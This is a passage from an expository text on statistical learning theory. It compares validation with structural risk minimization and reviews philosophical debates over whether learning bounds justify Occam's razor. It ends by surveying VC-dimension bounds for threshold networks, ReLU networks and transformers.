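The other drawback is that ERM has fewer examples to learn from. If the project holds out a tenth of its 40,000 pictures, ERM trains on 36,000. With c = 1, this raises the true error of both classes from 0.130, to 0.1305 for the small class and 0.133 for the large one. At a million pictures, where SRM chose the wrong class, each candidate's validation error is within half a percentage point of its true error. The candidates differ by about three points, so validation will almost certainly find the better one.

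Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, turned this into a comparison with any rival method, including SRM. Let γ be the fraction of the data held out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of validation on m examples is at most the error of the rival on (1 − γ)m examples, plus a term of order

√( ln(m/δ) / (γm) ).

The proof assumes only that the rival chooses from the same list of candidates, one for each class, and that the VC dimension of the class it chooses is at most polynomial in m. The rival can do no better than the best candidate on the list, and validation comes close to that candidate. Because the number of candidates is polynomial in m, its logarithm is of order ln m. The result holds for every source separately, whereas the usual bound for SRM compares SRM only with the best upper bound.

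The logarithmic bound holds only if the candidates are independent of the validation pictures. If the project team designs new rules after seeing the validation errors and tests them on the same pictures, the later candidates depend on the validation set, and counting the rules tried no longer gives a valid bound. The team then needs a fresh test set to measure the error of the final choice. Validation also needs labelled data, so unlike a VC bound, it cannot be used to decide in advance how many pictures to collect.

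### An experiment with intervals

Kearns and colleagues also tested the methods on a problem where they could calculate every true error exactly. The examples were points drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. The correct label alternated between "yes" and "no" over 100 equal segments, and random noise flipped each training label with a fixed probability. Class d contained every rule that switches its answer at most d times, so its VC dimension grows with d. They found an algorithm that performs ERM exactly on these classes in time nearly proportional to the number of examples, so a poor search for the best-fitting rule could not distort the comparison.

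They compared three ways to choose d:

- A form of SRM that Vapnik called guaranteed risk minimization, with the penalty (d/m)(1 + √(1 + train·m/d)), where train is the training error in class d.
- The minimum description length principle, which looks for the shortest description of the labels. The description lists the places where the rule switches and then the examples that the rule gets wrong.
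- Validation, with a tenth of the examples held out.

Vapnik's original penalty replaces d with d(ln(2m/d) + 1). Kearns and colleagues left out the logarithmic factor because it made the method uncompetitive. For example, with 2,000 examples and 20 per cent noise, a rule with the correct 100 switches would have a training error near 0.2. Its penalty would be about 0.16 without the logarithmic factor and 0.55 with it. A rule that gives the same answer everywhere would have a training error of about 0.5 and almost no penalty, so the original formula would rank it above the correct class. The SRM results therefore apply to a version whose penalty no longer guarantees an upper bound on the true error.

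With 20 per cent noise and up to 3,000 examples, none of the three methods was best at every sample size. Each point on the learning curves is an average over 10 trials. Below about 1,000 examples, minimum description length had the lowest error and SRM the highest. At 500 examples, SRM selected about 40 switches, too few to follow the 100 segments. Minimum description length selected about 200, enough to fit every noisy label. Below about 1,000 examples, fitting the noise raised the error less than missing segments did.

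Between about 1,000 and 2,500 examples the order reversed. SRM reached 100 switches at about 1,500 examples and stayed there. Minimum description length kept fitting the noise, with about 650 switches at 2,000 examples, and its error stayed near 0.2, the noise rate. Minimum description length then dropped abruptly to 100 switches, after which all three methods performed about equally well. Validation was never the best method, but it stayed close to the best at every sample size and did much better than SRM and minimum description length in the ranges where each was weak.

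Without noise, the three methods performed similarly. With 40 per cent noise, minimum description length was still fitting the noise at 15,000 examples. Validation results became more variable as the noise increased, especially in small samples.

Adjusting the penalty by a constant can make it suit one sample size but not another. When Kearns and colleagues halved the SRM penalty, the error fell at small sample sizes. But as the sample grew, the method overfitted for a while, and it needed more examples than minimum description length had to return to 100 switches. When they increased the complexity term of minimum description length by a quarter, the method chose no switches until it had almost 2,000 examples. In the crossover example, too, changing c only moves the sample size at which a method changes classes.

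These results come from one artificial problem with a single input, although a randomly chosen pattern of segments gave similar results. Kearns and colleagues also proved a more general limitation. It applies to any method that picks the class with the lowest score, where the score depends only on training error and the ratio d/m and increases with both. For every sample size, there are two problems such that the method does badly on at least one of them, by an amount that does not shrink as m grows. Validation does well on both problems.

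In the first problem, the right answer is always "no", but the labels are noisy and the classes consist of rules that switch between "yes" and "no". The training error falls steadily as d increases, reaching zero before d = m/2, but every switch raises the true error. In the second problem, the inputs are strings of bits, and the right answer depends on whether the number of ones among the first m/2 bits is odd or even. Class d contains the rules of this kind that use only the first d bits. The training error barely changes until d reaches m/2, when both it and the true error drop to zero. With a small adjustment, Kearns and colleagues made the training error at low d higher in the first problem than in the second.

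To do well on the second problem, a method must give d = m/2 a lower score than every smaller d. In the first problem, the score at d = m/2 is the same, because the training error there is also zero, and the scores at low d are at least as high, because the training error is higher. The method therefore also rejects low d and returns a rule that fits noise. Any penalty amounts to an assumption about how training error relates to true error, and these two problems require opposite assumptions. This result is consistent with the oracle inequality for SRM, which is vacuous at d = m/2 because its penalty there is above 1.

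Kearns and colleagues concede that the two problems have to be tailored to the sample size, and that the odd-or-even rule has an unusually abrupt learning curve. The same kind of rule can make validation fail. Suppose the right answer depends on some of the first 0.95m bits. With all m examples, ERM in the right class will almost certainly find the rule. If the project holds out a tenth of the examples for validation, the remaining 0.9m are too few to determine which bits matter, and every candidate on the list is likely to be no better than guessing.

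## Do the bounds justify a preference for simplicity?

When two rules fit the pictures equally well, SRM returns the one with the smaller penalty, which usually comes from the class of lower capacity. This resembles Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. Some computer scientists have presented theorems about learning as a proof of the maxim. Whether they are right depends on whether "simple" describes a rule or a class of rules, because the bounds treat the two very differently.

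### Rules with short descriptions

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's Razor*, measured the simplicity of a rule by the length of its description. Suppose that a fixed language assigns strings of bits to rules, as a programming language does. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) strings of at most L bits, so fewer than 2^(L+1) rules have such a short description. Fix L in advance. If a learner then finds a rule of at most L bits that makes no mistakes on m examples, the finite-class bound for the realizable case limits its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

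((L + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.7 per cent for L = 100, 7 per cent for L = 1,000 and 69 per cent for L = 10,000. The last bound is useless because a description of 10,000 bits is long enough to list the labels of all the training pictures.

Ideally, the learner would return the shortest description that fits the sample. For some classes, finding it is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably does not exist. Blumer and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement. If the right answer has a description of ℓ bits, an "Occam algorithm" must return, in polynomial time, a rule that fits all m examples and has a description of at most ℓ^c m^α bits, where c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1.

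Because α is less than 1, the permitted description length grows more slowly than the data. With ℓ = 100, c = 1 and α = 1/2, the learner may use 100√m bits, and the bound on the true error falls from 0.69 at 10,000 examples to 0.069 at a million and 0.0069 at 100 million. A class that has an Occam algorithm is therefore PAC learnable in polynomial time. Blumer and colleagues concluded that Occam's razor yields hypotheses that "with high probability will be predictive of future observations".

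### What the proof counts

The proof uses the length of the descriptions only to limit the number of rules. The computer scientist Judea Pearl noticed this in a 1978 study of simplicity and credibility, which Sterkenburg quotes. Pearl wrote that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", since an arbitrary set with the same number of rules would have given identical results.

Suppose the project fixes 1,000 rules in advance, each of which takes a million bits to describe. If one of them makes no mistakes on 10,000 pictures, the bound on its true error is 0.1 per cent. That is about a seventh of the bound for rules of at most 100 bits, because there are far more than 1,000 of those short rules. Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes the same point with a set of rules picked out by prime numbers. Most of them have enormous serial numbers and so must be very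 long programs, but the guarantee holds because there are few of them. A random set of the same density would have the same guarantee.

Description length also depends on the language. A rule that takes a million bits to write in one programming language can be a single short command in another that has the rule built in.

Pedro Domingos, another computer scientist, distinguished two versions of Occam's razor in the late 1990s. The first is to prefer simple rules because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second, which Domingos rejected, is that of two rules with the same training error, the simpler one probably has the lower true error. Domingos granted that if we choose a small set of rules before looking at the data, and by luck one of them fits well, we can expect it to do well on new data. But we can't use the theorems to decide which small set to choose.

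In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann developed the objection into a rival theorem. Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm searches as many rules as the Occam algorithm, but takes the most complex in the class instead of the simplest. It needs no more examples, so if the 1987 theorem supports a preference for simple rules, Herrmann's supports a preference for complex ones. Herrmann added that both algorithms can fail if the right answer is not in the set they search, and concluded that the 1987 theorem relies on an unstated assumption that every such set contains something close to the right answer.

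### A reply to Herrmann

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025, preprint) answer both points in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*. First, a language may have infinitely many descriptions of the same rule, because one can always add useless steps to a program. There is then no longest description, so "the most complex rules" do not exist. One could allow only the shortest description of each rule, but finding it can be NP-hard.

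Second, the Occam algorithm does not need the extra assumption. Its limit of ℓ^c m^α bits is never below ℓ, so the set it searches always contains the right answer. A learner has to know something about the right answer in advance to be sure that some other small set contains it, but a learner without that knowledge can start with the shortest descriptions and raise the limit until a rule fits.

The second point is stronger, but it does not favour simplicity as such. Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that any other discrete quantity with a lowest value would work in place of length. A project could number all the rules in an arbitrary order and work through the list. If the learner divides δ among the rules by weights, as SRM divides it among classes, the error bound for a rule with weight w that makes no training mistakes is ln(1/(wδ))/m. At most 1,000 rules can have a weight of 1/1,000 or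 more. Learning theory therefore requires a learner to favour a few rules over the rest, but does not determine which ones. *Understanding Machine Learning* presents a bound of this kind as a justification of Occam's razor, but then explains that no rule is inherently better at generalizing than another.

Herrmann also complained that the theorem runs in the less interesting direction, from Occam algorithms to learnability. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had already proved a partial converse in 1990. It covers classes in which any rule with a list of exceptions attached is still in the class. A learner's rule is wrong on only a small share of the sample, so listing those mistakes as exceptions gives a rule that fits every example and has a description shorter than the sample. In their version, the description's length depended on δ. Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed that dependence in *On the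 equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis do not take this as evidence for the razor. The converse shows that a learnable class of this kind has an Occam algorithm, but not that this algorithm performs better than other learners. They agree with Herrmann that the theorems give no reason to think simple rules are more likely to be right, and value Occam algorithms for practical reasons. They call the 1987 paper's remarks about the razor "decorative prose", which readers in the field know not to take literally. One of the paper's four authors later described Occam algorithms as choosing from a small class, without mentioning simplicity.

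### Simple classes

Counting descriptions also fails for rules with real-valued parameters, since finite strings cannot describe them all. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) replaced the count with the VC dimension and got the same d/m rate, up to a logarithm, as the ghost-sample proof in the realizable case. Their bound does not depend on how complex the individual rule is.

In 2024 Sterkenburg based an argument for simplicity on this feature of the theory. By the fundamental theorem, a learner can have a distribution-free guarantee on its estimation error only if the class has finite VC dimension, and the guarantee becomes stronger as d falls. Researchers who want such a guarantee should therefore express what they already assume about fish as a class with as low a VC dimension as their knowledge allows. Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends argument because it supports a simple class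 as the means to a guarantee, and it does not assume that the right answer is simple.

The argument can only be about classes of rules, because a single rule has no capacity of its own. The cut-off at 300 belongs to the class of cut-offs, with VC dimension 1, to the class of half-planes, with VC dimension 3, and to the class of all rules, with infinite VC dimension. A class that contains only one rule has VC dimension 0, however intricate the rule. If ERM returns the cut-off at 300, the guarantee depends on which class it searched. Familiar rankings of single rules by simplicity often match the capacity of their classes. For example, polynomials of low degree form a class of low VC dimension. Sterkenburg thinks this could help explain why simple rules often do well, but not justify preferring them.

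Capacity has an advantage over most measures of a single rule's simplicity because it does not depend on how we describe the rules. If the project plots the logarithm of size instead of size, straight boundaries become curves, so a rule that looked simple now looks complicated. The class still produces exactly the same labellings of the pictures, so its VC dimension is still 3. Redescribing the data can change the VC dimension, for instance if we treat every pair of pictures as one example. But that also halves the number of examples, and the guarantee still holds for the new problem.

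The guarantee is relative to the best rule in the class. Cut-offs on size and cut-offs on brightness both have VC dimension 1 and get the same bound on estimation error, even if size identifies seabass well and brightness is no better than guessing. Sterkenburg accepts this point, which Domingos also makes. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no class is good for every source, so the theory cannot justify the initial choice of class. Sterkenburg sides with philosophers such as Charles Peirce and Isaac Levi, who hold that inquiry always starts from beliefs that nobody currently doubts. For them, the useful question is how to improve these beliefs, and a guarantee relative to a class helps to answer it.

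The project also needs knowledge about fish to decide how far to lower capacity. A class containing only the rule "never seabass" has VC dimension 0 and zero estimation error, but it misses every seabass. If that knowledge is too vague to translate into a class with a useful bound, the argument doesn't help the project choose a class.

A stronger guarantee may also matter little if the real source is easy to learn from, as in the example with 1,000 levels of brightness, where the class with the larger VC bound had the smaller estimation error.

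### Parameters and falsifiability

Vapnik did not think the theory supported Occam's razor. In a 1998 book, he took the razor to recommend the explanation with the fewest free parameters, and wrote that it is "misleading and perhaps should be discarded" from the statistical theory of inference. The class of sine rules shows why, since it has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, who wrote about the theory for philosophers, also prefer to treat VC dimension as an alternative to simplicity.

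Part of this disagreement is about what "simple" means. The sine class is simple if we count parameters. Sterkenburg calls it complex because it can fit so many patterns of data, and regards VC dimension as one reasonable measure of simplicity among several. The theory supports preferring classes with low capacity, whether or not we call them simple. It doesn't support preferring a class with fewer parameters unless that class also has lower capacity.

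Karl Popper had a similar idea of simplicity. He equated a theory's simplicity with its falsifiability, meaning how easily observations could contradict it, and held that theories with fewer parameters are more falsifiable. In 2009 David Corfield, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vapnik argued that VC dimension is a better measure of falsifiability than Popper's.

By definition, if a class has VC dimension d, every set of d + 1 points has a labelling that no rule in the class produces. If the labels contain no noise, observing that labelling refutes the whole class. For example, three sizes labelled yes, no, yes in increasing order refute the class of intervals. By contrast, for any n, there is a set of n points on which no labels could refute the sine class.

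However, low VC dimension and falsifiability are not quite the same. No sine rule gives the labels yes, yes, no, yes at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a scientist who can choose the points can refute that class with four observations. The learner in VC theory has to take whatever points the source supplies, and the class may shatter them.

Falsifiability also gives an intuitive reading of the bounds. Half-planes can produce at most 9,902 of the roughly 1.3 × 10^30 possible labellings of 100 pictures. If the labels were coin tosses, the chance that some half-plane fitted them all would be below 10^−26. A half-plane that fits 100 real pictures has therefore passed a test that it would almost certainly have failed if size and brightness had nothing to do with the label. If a class shatters the 100 pictures, a perfect fit was certain beforehand, so it is no evidence that the features are related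 to the label. With noisy labels, no observation refutes a class outright, but a low training error is still more informative if the class could easily have had a high one.

### Trading fit for simplicity

In the 2026 preprint, Sterkenburg extends the argument to the many projects that can't honestly commit to one class of low VC dimension. If a project starts from a very rich class that SRM can handle, such as all polynomial separators, it must give up some fit for lower capacity to get any guarantee from a finite sample.

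Sterkenburg proves that ERM on the whole rich class fails, using a source that changes with the sample size m. For any rule h in a class of infinite VC dimension, the source draws uniformly from 2m points that the class shatters and, with probability two-thirds, labels each example as h does. The true error of h is then one third. In a sample of m examples, about 61 per cent are the only example at their point. ERM copies the label at each of these points, including the third of labels that contradict h. On average, the rule it returns disagrees with h on at least a tenth of the 2m points, and each disagreement raises the error there from one third to two-thirds. ERM's error therefore exceeds that of h by at least about 3 percentage points on average, however large m is. The oracle inequality rules out this failure for SRM.

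This rules out ERM but not every other method without a capacity penalty. Sterkenburg acknowledges this and names cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, as a possible exception. The hold-out result of Kearns and colleagues strengthens the case for this exception, since validation does well without such a penalty. It is therefore doubtful that a project with plenty of labelled pictures needs to trade fit for simplicity.

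A second difficulty is that SRM's guarantee is better if a good rule lies in an early class and worse if it does not, so using SRM may seem to require believing that the world is simple. Sterkenburg answers with an argument from "luckiness", an idea that Peter Grünwald and others developed for the minimum description length principle. The argument is that SRM can improve the guarantee a lot if one is lucky and a good rule lies in an early class, and worsens it only a little otherwise.

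Sterkenburg considers 100 nested classes, where class n has VC dimension n. ERM on the largest class has a bound proportional to √(100 + ln(1/δ)). SRM with equal weights has a bound proportional to √(n + ln 100 + ln(1/δ)) if class n contains the best rule. The comparison below uses δ = 0.05 and holds for any number of examples.

| Earliest class containing the best rule | SRM bound divided by ERM bound |
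|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 75 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

SRM has the better bound for the first 95 classes and a slightly worse one for the last five. The term ln 100, which accounts for searching 100 classes instead of one, is only 4.6, while the capacity term is 75 smaller for the 25th class than for the last.

The ratios barely depend on constants. In the explicit VC formula with 10,000 examples, the bound for the 25th class is still 0.56 of the ERM bound, and the bound for the last class is less than 1 per cent above it. But the bound on the gap for the 25th class is 0.40, and the estimation error may be twice that, so even this smaller bound may be too loose to be useful.

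Luckiness also compares guarantees, not errors. In the earlier example with VC dimensions of 4 and 100 and a million pictures, SRM chose the small class and had a true error about 3 percentage points higher than ERM on the large class. The project was unlucky there, and the extra error was much larger than the tiny difference between the two guarantees.

Sterkenburg argues that SRM can help the unlucky project in a different way, by showing which class it chose and so how large the penalty is. If the chosen rule comes from an early class and has a low training error, the project has reason to trust it. If the class is early but the training error is high, the true error is probably high too, and the project should reconsider its list of classes. A rule from a late class suggests that the list was a poor match for the problem, though Sterkenburg makes this last point only informally.

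The project must fix the list of classes before anyone looks at the pictures. Otherwise, someone could find an intricate rule that fits every picture, add a class containing only that rule, and have SRM return it with almost no penalty. The guarantee does not cover a class built from the sample.

### Facts about the river

The philosopher John Norton argues that scientists who appeal to simplicity are relying on background facts about their subject, not on simplicity itself. To fit a curve, they have to know how errors arise, which variables and functions suit the subject, and which families of curves correspond to the stronger or more probable processes and so should be considered first.

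Suppose that seabass swim past the camera with the tide. If a project's list of classes began with rules that repeat every twelve and a half hours, an early class would contain a good rule. If the list instead consisted of polynomials in the time of day, ordered by degree, a good rule would appear late or never. Both lists run from low to high capacity, and the same luckiness argument can be made for either, but the first project does better because its list was chosen using knowledge of tides.

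Sterkenburg replies that a preference for low capacity is a strategy, not a claim about the world, so it can be sensible even for someone who doubts that the list of classes matches the subject. This answers the charge of circularity, because the luckiness argument does not assume that an early class contains a good rule. But Norton is still right about most of what matters in practice. The theory supports having some list, but how much a project gains from it depends on the facts used to order it.

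*Simple Models in Complex Worlds* (Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, 2022) derives upper bounds for SRM and ERM that show how much a preference for simplicity can hurt when the world is complex. In the paper's setting, neither the simple class S nor the complex class C contains the other. The best rule in the correct class has a true error Δ lower than that of the best rule in the other, and the method must pick a rule from the correct class with probability at least 1 − δ.

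Let pen(S) and pen(C) be the penalties from the VC bound. With high probability, the lowest training error in each class is within its penalty of the lowest true error in that class. ERM is then sure to pick the correct class if Δ is greater than pen(S) + pen(C), since both training errors may be off in the direction that favors the wrong class. SRM puts C at a further disadvantage of pen(C) − pen(S). If C is correct, this raises the threshold for Δ to 2 pen(C), and if S is correct, it lowers the threshold to 2 pen(S).

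For VC dimensions of 4 and 100, errors between 0 and 1, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, SRM with their formula for the penalty needs about 18,000 examples if the simple class is correct and about 402,000 if the complex class is correct. ERM needs about 139,000 either way, so SRM needs about 120,000 fewer examples than ERM in the first case and about 260,000 more in the second.

In Sterkenburg's sequence of 100 classes, by contrast, the unluckiest project needs only about 4.5 per cent more examples for SRM to match ERM's bound. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues require the method to identify the correct class, which can take a very large sample if the penalty favours the wrong one, whereas Sterkenburg requires a low true error. A rule from the wrong class may be nearly as accurate as the best rule in the right one. Such a rule is good enough for counting seabass, but not for finding out which process governs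 the migration.

Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues acknowledge that these sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary. Their theorems exclude nested classes, so they do not apply to a comparison of linear and quadratic boundaries.

### Prediction and truth

The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects to this line of argument. He writes that Occam's razor should "help one to select the true theory from among ...", while learning theory deals only with predicting more data from the same source. People also act on theories, and their actions can change the source. Suppose the project uses its classifier to open a gate for seabass. The gate changes which fish swim past the camera, but the bound on true error applied only to the old mixture of fish.

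Kelly adds that the usual account of overfitting depends on noise in the data, whereas the link between simplicity and truth should not. This criticism is only partly fair, because the memorizing rules fail even if every label is correct, and the bound still grows with d in the realizable case, where there is no noise. But the guarantees depend on random sampling, so they don't apply when a scientist's observations are not random draws from a stable source.

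Kelly's own defence of the razor is that a scientist who starts with the simplest theory and moves to a more complex one only when the data require it will take the most direct route to the truth, even if the truth is complex. This argument does not use probabilities of error. In the notebook entry *Occam's Razor*, Shalizi finds the idea promising but points out that the link between simplicity and efficient convergence is not obviously correct. To prove theorems about this link, Kelly and colleagues have had to define "complexity" and "faster" in ways that Shalizi finds less than compelling but expects can be improved.

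## What do VC bounds say about neural networks and transformers?

To recognize seabass from raw pixels instead of a few measurements, the project would probably use a neural network. A network has units arranged in L layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds an adjustable constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The first layer receives the pixels, later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones, and the sign of the last unit's total gives the answer. The network has W parameters, counting both weights and biases. If we fix the arrangement of the units and let the parameters vary, we get a hypothesis class, which has a VC dimension like any other.

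### Designing networks by counting parameters

The simplest activation function outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit that uses it, called a threshold unit, is a half-space, so the Sauer-Shelah lemma limits the number of ways it can label m pictures. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) extended this limit to whole networks. Once the first unit's labels for the m pictures are fixed, the second unit's inputs are fixed, so it too can label the pictures in only a limited number of ways, and so on through the network. For N units and W weights, the product of these limits is at most (Nem/W)^W. That is less than 2^m when m = 2W log2(eN), so the VC dimension is below 2W log2(eN).

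Baum and Haussler considered a network with W weights and N nodes, trained on at least (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε) examples. They showed that if some setting of the weights misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of the training examples, its true error is almost certainly at most ε. They called the constant 32 "undoubtably an overestimate". Dropping the constant and the logarithm leaves W/ε examples, or ten per weight for 90 per cent accuracy. Bernard Widrow had already proposed that rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler reported that it worked fairly well in practice.

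Engineers at the time also tried to keep W small. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network on zip code digits from American mail. They aimed to minimize the number of free parameters without weakening the network too much. In the first layer, a detector for a 5 by 5 patch of pixels slides across the image, so that 576 units share 26 parameters. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters. After training on 9,840 digits, it misread 1.1 per cent of them and 3.4 per cent of 2,707 test digits. They justified their approach by the network's "reduced entropy", a related measure of how much freedom a design leaves, and not by its VC dimension.

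The network has ten outputs, one for each digit, but the VC dimension concerns one yes-or-no question at a time, such as "is this a 3?". The output for that question depends on 841 of the parameters. Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb therefore gives 8,410 examples for 90 per cent accuracy, slightly fewer than the network was trained on. Their theorem gives about 3.8 million, even if we treat the network's smooth units as threshold units. (The calculation still works with shared weights, because a detector used in 576 places is one half-space applied to 576 times as many points.) So the advice that engineers could use came from the rule of thumb, which leaves out the theorem's constant and logarithm, and the theorem does not support it.

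*Optimal Brain Damage*, a companion paper by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, makes the link to VC theory more explicit. It cites Baum and Haussler for the view that networks with too many weights generalize badly from a fixed amount of data. It lists the VC dimension among the possible measures of complexity but uses the number of non-zero parameters, which it calls "time-honored (albeit inexact)". The method trains a network, estimates how much the training error would rise if each parameter were set to zero, deletes the parameters with the smallest estimated rise, and trains again. Deleting about 1,500 parameters from the 2,578-parameter network left the error on both training and test digits almost unchanged.

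Deleting parameters in this way uses the data to choose the class, so the VC dimension of the smaller network alone understates the capacity. Baum and Haussler also bounded the number of examples needed in this case. Suppose the learner may keep any 1,000 of a million connections, on at most 100 units, and wants 90 per cent accuracy. Compared with picking the 1,000 connections in advance, choosing them from the data multiplies the bound by about 2.3, while keeping all million multiplies it by more than a thousand.

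### Why depth adds capacity

For threshold units, the bound of order W log W is the right one, since Wolfgang Maass later constructed networks that reach it. The number of layers does not appear. It does appear for most modern networks, whose units usually output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and it is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of straight segments. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked out how high the VC dimension of such networks can go. Given W and L, the maximum lies between

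c WL log(W/L) and C WL log W,

where c and C are constants. Unless a network has almost as many layers as parameters, the two bounds have the same order.

To prove the upper bound, one fixes m pictures and asks how many labellings the network can produce as its parameters vary. Take a tiny network with one input x and two ReLU units, whose output is

w₃ max(0, w₁x) + w₄ max(0, w₂x).

For a given x, the signs of w₁x and w₂x divide the weight space into four regions. Within each region, the output is a single polynomial in the weights: 0, w₁w₃x, w₂w₄x, or w₁w₃x + w₂w₄x.

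The same happens layer by layer in a large network. In the first layer, each unit's total on each picture is a linear function of that unit's parameters. The signs of these totals divide the parameter space into regions. Within a region, the same first-layer units are switched off for a given picture, and the rest pass on their totals. The second-layer totals are then polynomials of degree 2 in each region, and their signs divide the region further. In layer i, the totals are polynomials of degree i. After the last hidden layer, the output on each picture is a fixed polynomial in each region, and its sign is the label.

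Hugh Warren's lemma limits the number of regions. It shows that K polynomials of degree D in n ≤ K variables have at most 2(2eKD/n)^n different sign patterns. Like the Sauer-Shelah lemma, it replaces 2^K with a polynomial in K, but the degree is the number of variables instead of the VC dimension. Let Wᵢ be the number of parameters in layers 1 to i. Layer i multiplies the number of regions by at most a polynomial in m of degree Wᵢ, so the bound on the total number of regions has degree W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L in m.

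The bound depends on depth through this sum, which counts a first-layer weight L times and a last-layer weight once. A ReLU unit's output changes continuously with every earlier weight, so the totals in each later layer still depend on the first-layer weights. Threshold units output only zeros and ones, which are constant within a region, so the totals in each layer depend only on that layer's own weights and every weight counts once.

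Bartlett and colleagues divide the sum by W and call the result the effective depth. It equals 5.5 for a ten-layer network with the same number of parameters in each layer, and it is close to 1 if nearly all the parameters are near the output. Moving parameters towards the input therefore raises the bound even if W and L stay the same.

The lower bound comes from a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights, as the sine class stored them in the decimal digits of α/π. To shatter n × k points, the construction indexes them by pairs (j, i) and gives the network n weights with k binary digits each. The i-th digit of weight j is the label of the point (j, i). The first layer selects weight j, the following layers extract its digits, and the last ones return digit i. In the simplest version, a network with 53 layers and 10,322 parameters shatters 100,000 points, almost ten per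 parameter.

The number of digits that a network can extract from a weight depends on its depth. Suppose a network must output the last binary digit of a whole number. That digit changes 2^k − 1 times as the input runs from 0 to 2^k − 1. The output of a piecewise linear network with W weights and L layers has at most about (CW/L)^L straight pieces, where C is a constant, so k can be at most of order L log(W/L). A sine wave changes sign infinitely often, which is why the sine class has infinite VC dimension with a single parameter, while every ReLU network has a finite one.

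### Transformers

Current language models are transformers, which process a sequence of T tokens (words or pieces of words) using the same parameters at every position. In each layer, a step called attention computes scores at each position for that position and all earlier ones, then averages the vectors at those positions, weighted according to the scores. An ordinary network of a few layers then processes each position separately. Because the number of parameters W does not depend on T, one might hope that the VC dimension doesn't either.

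The VC dimension of a transformer with W parameters and L layers grows only logarithmically with the input length T, according to *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026). The paper proves an upper bound of order WL log(TW) and constructs transformers that reach order WL log(TW/L). The theorem assumes ReLU units, no layer normalization (a rescaling step that real transformers include), and hard attention, in which each position puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position or splits it equally among ties. Real transformers use softmax attention, in which the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Yang and colleagues excluded softmax because it can imitate smooth activation functions, for which the known bounds are much worse.

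Hard attention fits the counting argument because the position it selects depends only on the signs of the differences between scores, and these differences are again polynomials in the parameters. Comparing every pair of positions from each position adds a factor of T³ to the number of polynomials in each layer. The bound on the number of regions raises that factor to a power of at most W, so the logarithm of the bound grows by only about 3W log T per layer.

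The lower-bound construction uses the input sequence as a lookup table. With 1,025 tokens, 1,024 positions can hold every possible string of ten labels. One attention step that reads the right position supplies the labels of ten points, so the transformer's parameters need to store only the address. A single weight can store an address for each layer in its digits, so about W weights and L layers can determine the labels of about 10WL points. Under this theorem, the bound grows slowly with context length. For a billion parameters, increasing the context from a thousand tokens to a million raises log(TW) by a quarter.

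Yang and colleagues also study transformers that write out T′ tokens of working before the answer. If some transformer in the class produces all the working correctly and the training data include it, a learner that picks parameters reproducing every token in the data needs on the order of WL log((T + T′)W)/ε training sequences, up to a factor of ln(1/ε). In the worst case, no other way of using the working improves on that order.

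In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyse softmax attention, with or without layer normalization. They fix the transformer's size and let only the input length n grow. The VC dimension is then at most of order n⁴ and, for some transformers, at least of order n. The bounds don't show how the constants depend on W and L.

The fourth power comes from the exponentials, one for each pair of positions. Their number grows like n², and the available theorem on equations with exponentials gives a bound whose logarithm grows with the square of that number. For the lower bound, Dooley and colleagues use n + 1 strings of n zeros and ones, one string for each possible number of ones. Changing only a fixed transformer's positional encoding, the numbers that mark each symbol's position, is enough to produce every labelling of these strings.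 Yang and colleagues keep the positional encoding fixed, so the contrast between n and log T does not show that softmax attention by itself adds capacity.

The upper bound also limits what a transformer can represent, however much data it has. The class of functions that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs in the input has a VC dimension of order n⁵, which grows faster than the n⁴ in the upper bound. For long enough inputs, a softmax transformer of any given size therefore cannot compute some of these functions, whatever its parameters.

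| Class | Upper bound, up to constants | Lower bound for some networks | What grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold units | W log W | W log W | W |
| Piecewise linear units | WL log W | WL log(W/L) | W and L |
| Transformer, hard attention | WL log(TW) | WL log(TW/L) | W, L and T |
| Transformer, softmax attention | n⁴ | n | only the input length n |

### A million parameters and 50,000 images

Take a ReLU network with W = 1,000,000 and L = 10, trained on 50,000 labelled images. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its VC dimension is WL, or 10 million. The bound on the estimation error is then

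√(WL/m) = √(10,000,000/50,000) ≈ 14.

An error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would require WL/0.05², or 4 billion, images. Even if some setting of the parameters had zero true error, the faster rate WL/m would give a bound of 200, and the project would still need 200 million images to reach 0.05.

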